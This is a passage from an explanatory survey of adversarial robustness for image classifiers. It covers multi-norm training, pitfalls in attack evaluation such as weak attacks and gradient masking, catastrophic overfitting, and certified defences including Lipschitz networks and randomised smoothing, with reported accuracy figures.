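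*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks instead of one. It derives them from points along a path between trained networks, and a router determines how to use them for each image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, its union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD, but it still failed on more than four in five images in at least one norm. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, its union accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD.

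Adding more kinds of attack makes the conflict worse. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a network robust to l-infinity attacks and measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Overall, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains. Training against l_p attacks usually improved robustness to semantic changes, such as shifts in colour, but training on most semantic changes reduced l_p robustness.

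### Weak attacks

An evaluation can report a high robust accuracy simply because its attack was weak. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network scored 51.3% against 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack, at the same radius. Croce and Hein found much larger differences for l1. Two defences with published robust accuracies of 81.2% and 59.6% fell to 15.1% and 7.6%. (They had to retrain the first one themselves because its authors did not supply the network.)

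Gradient masking often shows up when a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one. For one network in Croce and Hein's tests, a gradient-based attack left 75.0% of images correctly classified, while a random search left about 20%. For sTRADES, robust accuracy was at least 80% under PGD for sparse changes and 61% under random search.

Another check is to remove the limit on the attack. At an l-infinity radius of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studied networks that read marks on ballots, reports a case where the network still classified 16% of the images correctly under an unlimited attack. The attack must have failed to find changes that would fool the network, since such changes always exist at that radius.

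Testing some defences properly requires an attack designed for them. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence combines many predictions from randomly altered copies of an image, which masks the gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted standard attacks to handle the randomness and reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report had underestimated the defence's robustness because a bug produced changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. Measuring the size of the change to each image before counting it as a success would reveal this kind of error.

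### Radii and pixel limits

Results for the same norm are not comparable if the radii differ. The same l1 specialist network scored 70.6% at radius 8 and 60.3% at radius 12. Union accuracy has the same problem. *S2O* (2026) uses two sets of radii, one with 2/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, the other with 8/255 and 1.5, and both with 12 for l1. Published radii can also be wrong. One team told Croce and Hein that its result, listed at an l1 radius of 2000/255, had actually used a radius of 12.

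An attack that ignores the limits on pixel values may produce values below 0 or above 1, which no image can contain, and make a network look more vulnerable than it is. The network can also look more robust than it is if the attack handles these limits badly and wastes its perturbation budget.

Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.5, the l1 radius is 0.5, and a gradient step would raise them by 1 and 0.3. Projecting onto the l1 ball first reduces the change to (0.5, 0). Clipping the first pixel to the maximum value of 1 then leaves (0.1, 0), which uses only a fifth of the budget. The nearest change to the original step that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3), which uses four fifths. Two earlier l1 attacks, including Tramèr and Boneh's, applied the limits one after the other. Croce and Hein showed how to compute the exact projection in about the same time, and it strengthened nearly all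 the attacks they tried. Final changes that fall well short of the radius, even though useful pixels still have room to move, are a warning sign of this problem.

### Overfitting to the attack or to the images

To save time, some methods use only one step of inner search. Training can then collapse suddenly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist only that single step, so it stays accurate on unaltered images while its robust accuracy drops to almost zero. With one-step l-infinity training at a radius of 12/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 80% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% on attacked ones.

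*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a guard against weight drift, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about half a point above the best earlier fast method. Only multi-step training, which took several times as much computation, did better in the comparison.

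Training against l1 attacks can collapse even when the attack takes several steps. Croce and Hein cite an earlier attempt that ended with less than 8% robust accuracy at radius 12. They suspect that the usual l1 attack always changes about the same number of coordinates, so the network never trains on the rest of the ball. Their own attack starts by changing many coordinates and gradually changes fewer, and training with it produced the 60.3% network. Testing with a different kind of attack reveals both sorts of collapse.

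Robust overfitting develops more slowly, and a stronger training attack doesn't prevent it. The network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robust accuracy on new images stalls or falls. Tramèr and Boneh's multi-norm networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only about 60% on attacked test images. The usual precaution is to attack a separate validation set after each pass through the training data and keep the version of the network that does best. Using the test images to choose that version would inflate the reported accuracy.

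## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed within a budget

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so only a certificate can show that a prediction is safe. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that for ordinary ReLU networks, deciding whether any change within a budget alters a prediction is NP-complete. Faster methods calculate a radius within which the prediction is guaranteed to hold, although the true margin may be larger.

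### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network usually computes a score for each category and answers with the highest. It is Lipschitz with constant L if a change of l_p size r moves the list of scores by at most Lr, also measured in l_p. The gap between two scores is a linear function of that list, with weights 1 and −1. By the dual-norm formula, the gap shrinks by at most 2^(1/q)Lr, where q is the dual exponent. The prediction therefore holds within a radius of

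$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{2^{1/q}\,L}.$$

The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for l1, √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. Suppose L is 1 in l2 and the two highest scores are 2.1 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog". The gap is 0.6, so no perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.6/√2, or about 0.424, can change the prediction. Multiplying every score by ten would not raise this bound, because L would also be ten times as large.

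The calculation takes one run of the network, but it requires a known value of L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid value, but often one that is far too large. For example, if one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing. The true constant is 1, but the product is 100, so the certified radius is a hundredth of what it could be. Designers avoid this by using layers that preserve l2 lengths, such as rotations, whose constants are exactly 1. Training then has to produce wide gaps between the scores.

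A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

### A certificate for p below 1

Levine and Feizi built the main certified defence for p below 1. It measures a change δ by the sum |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p and hides most of each image from the network, so that small changes usually don't affect the network's input.

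They started from their own earlier method for l1, which places dividers along the range of each colour value, a distance Λ apart and with a random offset. The network receives only the dividers on either side of the value. With dividers at 0.07, 0.27, 0.47 and so on, 0.5 and 0.6 both appear as "between 0.47 and 0.67". A change of size t crosses a divider with probability t/Λ, or with certainty if t is larger than Λ. The probability that the network's input differs between two images is therefore at most the l1 distance between them divided by Λ. The final classifier runs the network on many placements of the dividers and takes a vote, so each category's share of the votes can change by at most this probability.

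For p below 1, the crossing probability has to grow like t^p instead of t. Levine and Feizi achieve this by making the width random too. At p = 1/2, the rule for each colour value depends on a parameter α of at least 1:

- With probability 1 − 1/α, the network learns nothing about the value.
- With probability 1/(2α), the width is 1, so there is a single divider and the network learns only which side of it the value is on.
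- With probability 1/(2α), the width is the square of a random number between 0 and 1, which usually gives finer information.

A change of size t then crosses a divider with probability exactly √t/α. The narrow widths make small changes relatively easy to detect, which is appropriate because small changes use so much of the budget.

An attack whose p-th powers sum to s can lower the winner's vote share by s/α and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of

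$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\times\text{gap in vote shares}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose α is 18 and the two leading categories get 80% and 10% of the votes. Then s can be as large as 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, which gives a radius of 6.3² ≈ 39.7 when p = 1/2. The attacker can replace six colour values completely, or move about 100 of them by 1/255 each, without changing the prediction. Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius is at most 9² = 81.

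Levine and Feizi calculate the vote shares exactly, whereas random placements would only give an estimate. They can do this because digital images have only 256 levels per colour value, so only finitely many divider positions matter, and because the proof doesn't require different colour values to have independent dividers. They write one list of 1,000α equally likely settings and step each colour value through it from a different starting point. At α = 18, every value has gone through the whole list after 18,000 runs, so the average is exact. The list only approximates the ideal probabilities, but Levine and Feizi choose it so that no crossing probability is too high for the guarantee to hold.

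### Comparison with converting an l1 certificate

An l1 certificate of radius r also covers the p = 1/2 ball of radius r. If no value can change by more than 1 and r is above 1, the certificate covers a larger p = 1/2 radius of r². This is because a change of size t is then at most √t, so the l1 size of a perturbation is at most the sum of the square roots of its changes, which is the square root of its p = 1/2 size. For example, an l1 radius of 6.3 gives a p = 1/2 radius of about 39.7.

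At equal vote shares and large α, the two methods therefore certify the same radius, but the network votes less accurately with the l1 method. An l1 certificate of 6.3 also protects against moving about 1,600 values by one step each, which the p = 1/2 budget doesn't allow, and this unnecessary protection requires hiding more of the image. At α = 18, a single run on CIFAR-10 was right 49.5% of the time with the l1 dividers, 60.8% with those for p = 1/2 and 65.4% with those for p = 1/3.

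The table compares certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best over seven values of α, with or without an extra training penalty for unstable predictions.

| Budget | Values an attacker can rewrite completely | Designed for this p | Converted from l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, radius 10 | 3 | 56.7% | 42.7% |
| p = 1/2, radius 40 | 6 | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| p = 1/2, radius 80 | 8 | 16.3% | 7.0% |
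| p = 1/3, radius 90 | 4 | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| p = 1/3, radius 360 | 7 | 44.1% | 24.8% |
| p = 1/3, radius 720 | 8 | 20.8% | 6.1% |

The radii allow an attacker to rewrite only a few of the 3,072 values, even though they look large. The specialised networks were also more accurate on unaltered images, at 60% to 75% compared with 50% to 60%.

The method also works on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. In a test on 500 of these photographs, one network classified over half correctly when they were unaltered and certified many to a p = 1/2 radius close to 80. At α = 18, single runs were correct 49.8% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the l1 method.

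As p goes to 0 with the cap on the sum fixed, the method becomes a simple defence for Hamming budgets. It divides the pixels into α groups, runs the network once on each, and counts each output as a vote. Changing a pixel can affect only one vote. If 20 of 25 votes go to "cat" and 3 to "dog", an attacker who changes eight pixels can at most reduce the lead to 12 against 11. Levine and Feizi's earlier randomised version, which runs the network on random selections of pixels, certified somewhat more, especially on ImageNet. However, it took 16 seconds per image on four graphics processors, while the exact version averaged 0.13 seconds on one, even with 100 groups.

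### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote, but over copies of the input with random noise added. It works with any network, and the best-known version uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the leading category has vote share s₁ and the runner-up s₂, the prediction holds within an l2 radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_1)-\Phi^{-1}(s_2)\right),$$

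where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 84% and 16%, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1 and −1, so the radius is 0.5.

The worst case for this bound is a network whose decision region is a halfspace. If 84% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is one standard deviation of the noise away, which is 0.5 here. An attacker who moves the input 0.5 straight towards the boundary lowers the correct class's share of the vote to 50%. For any other network with the same vote shares, the attacker has to move the input at least as far to do the same.

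The certificate is probabilistic because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if every copy gets the same answer, a sample of that size can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

Yang and colleagues also worked out which noise suits which norm. For l1 it is uniform noise, which moves each coordinate by a random amount between −λ and λ. The noisy copies fill a cube, and if the cube shifts slightly, the share of its volume that falls outside the original cube is proportional to the l1 size of the shift. If the winner's share is s₁, the certified l1 radius is λ(2s₁ − 1), which is 1.6 for λ = 2 and a share of 90%. Earlier work had used Laplace noise, which peaks sharply at zero. Replacing it with uniform noise raised certified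 accuracy at an l1 radius of 2 from 16% to 43% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 42% on ImageNet.

For Hamming budgets, the noise has to replace or hide whole values, because an attacker can change a single value enough to overwhelm noise of any fixed size.

### Why certified radii shrink for p above 2

Dividing the radius of an l2 certificate by √d converts it to an l-infinity radius, so an l2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image becomes only 0.009, or 2.3/255. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it becomes 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest possible change in a digital image's pixel values.

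Three papers from 2020 showed that better noise cannot remove this dependence on the dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a network that compares the sum of all the coordinates with a cutoff. Independent noise largely cancels in the sum, whose standard deviation is only σ√d, or 27.7 for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5. An l-infinity attacker can move every coordinate in the same direction, so moving each by 0.009 shifts the sum by 27.7. That is enough to reduce an 84% vote to 50%, so the converted certificate is exact for this network.

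Other kinds of independent noise have the same problem, because the total still has standard deviation σ√d. Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest radius such noise can certify for every network shrinks as

$$d^{\,1/p-1/2}\quad\text{for } p>2.$$

With the vote shares and σ above, their bound for l-infinity on CIFAR-10 is 0.016, or about 4/255, whatever the shape of the noise.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that to guarantee a fixed l-infinity radius for every network, the noise variance must grow in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of coordinates, even if the noise in different coordinates is dependent. With Gaussian noise and an 84% vote, certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes a standard deviation of 1.75. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so this much noise would hide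 most of the picture. Yang and colleagues extended the result to noise that depends on the input, and showed that for every p of at least 1, no noise gives a certified radius that scales better with d than the Gaussian one.

These theorems apply to certificates that use only the vote shares. Knowing more about the network can help. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for example, also uses the gradient of the vote share, which measures how quickly the vote changes in each direction, to certify l1, l2 and l-infinity radii. Yang and colleagues mention another method that collects more statistics about the network but takes about 100 times as long.

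### Covering every norm from l1 to l-infinity

Certificates for l1 and l-infinity together also cover some changes in every l_p norm in between. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated how large a change they cover in each norm. Suppose an image with 3,072 values has an l1 certificate of 2 and an l-infinity certificate of 1/32, which is close to 8/255. A change falls outside both only if its l1 size exceeds 2 and its largest entry exceeds 1/32. The smallest such change in l2 moves one value by just over 1/32 and spreads the rest of the l1 change evenly over the other 3,071. Its l2 size is only 0.047, so the two certificates together guarantee little in l2.

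The guarantee is much stronger where the network is linear. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into convex pieces and computes a linear function on each. If the piece around an image contains both balls, it also contains their convex hull, and a linear classifier that gives one answer throughout both balls gives the same answer throughout the hull. The smallest l2 change outside the hull moves 64 values by just over 1/32 each and has size 0.25, more than five times the previous figure. When the ratio of the l1 radius r₁ to the l-infinity radius r∞ is a whole number, the general formula is

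$$r_p=r_1\left(\frac{r_\infty}{r_1}\right)^{1-1/p}\quad\text{for } 1\le p\le\infty.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of features. Croce and Hein train networks to keep the decision boundaries and the edges of the linear pieces far from the training images in both l1 and l-infinity distance. On four datasets, this produced the first networks with useful certificates for l1, l2 and l-infinity at once.

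The formula does not extend below p = 1. Changing a single value by slightly more than 2 exceeds both certified radii, and the size of that change is the same for every p. Without a limit on pixel values, the two certificates therefore guarantee a radius of only 2 at p = 1/2. With values between 0 and 1, the better conversion raises this to 4. The l1 certificate alone gives the same radius in both cases.

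### Certified accuracy in 2026

For l2, the leading methods are randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) achieved the best results among Lipschitz networks by making them much larger. Earlier designs used a lot of computation to keep each layer length-preserving. LipNeXt's layer updates nearly preserve this property, and it periodically corrects the small errors. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of part of the data.

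The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and used extra synthetic training images. It classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an l2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. BRONet, a 2025 network with 68 million parameters, reached 87.2% on unaltered images and 54.5% at 108/255, so the extra size improved ordinary accuracy much more than robustness at that radius. On ImageNet, versions of LipNeXt with two billion parameters had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1.

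The table lists this result alongside the CIFAR-10 figures for other norms. The l-infinity row is converted from the l2 result, and the l1 result involved pre-training on other images.

| Budget | Method | Year | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 1.9/255 | LipNeXt, converted | 2026 | 55.8% |
| l2, 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 2026 | 55.8% |
| l1, 4 | smoothing with uniform noise | 2020 | 33% |
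| p = 1/2, 40 | random-width dividers | 2022 | 42.3% |

These figures are far below networks' accuracies under attack. The best l2 network on RobustBench classified 87.3% of images correctly at a radius of 0.5, which is larger than the 0.42 at which LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. The two networks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from conservative certificates and how much from the restrictions that make a network certifiable. A Lipschitz certificate equals the true margin only if the score gap closes at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to meet this condition by using the distance to the boundary as the score.
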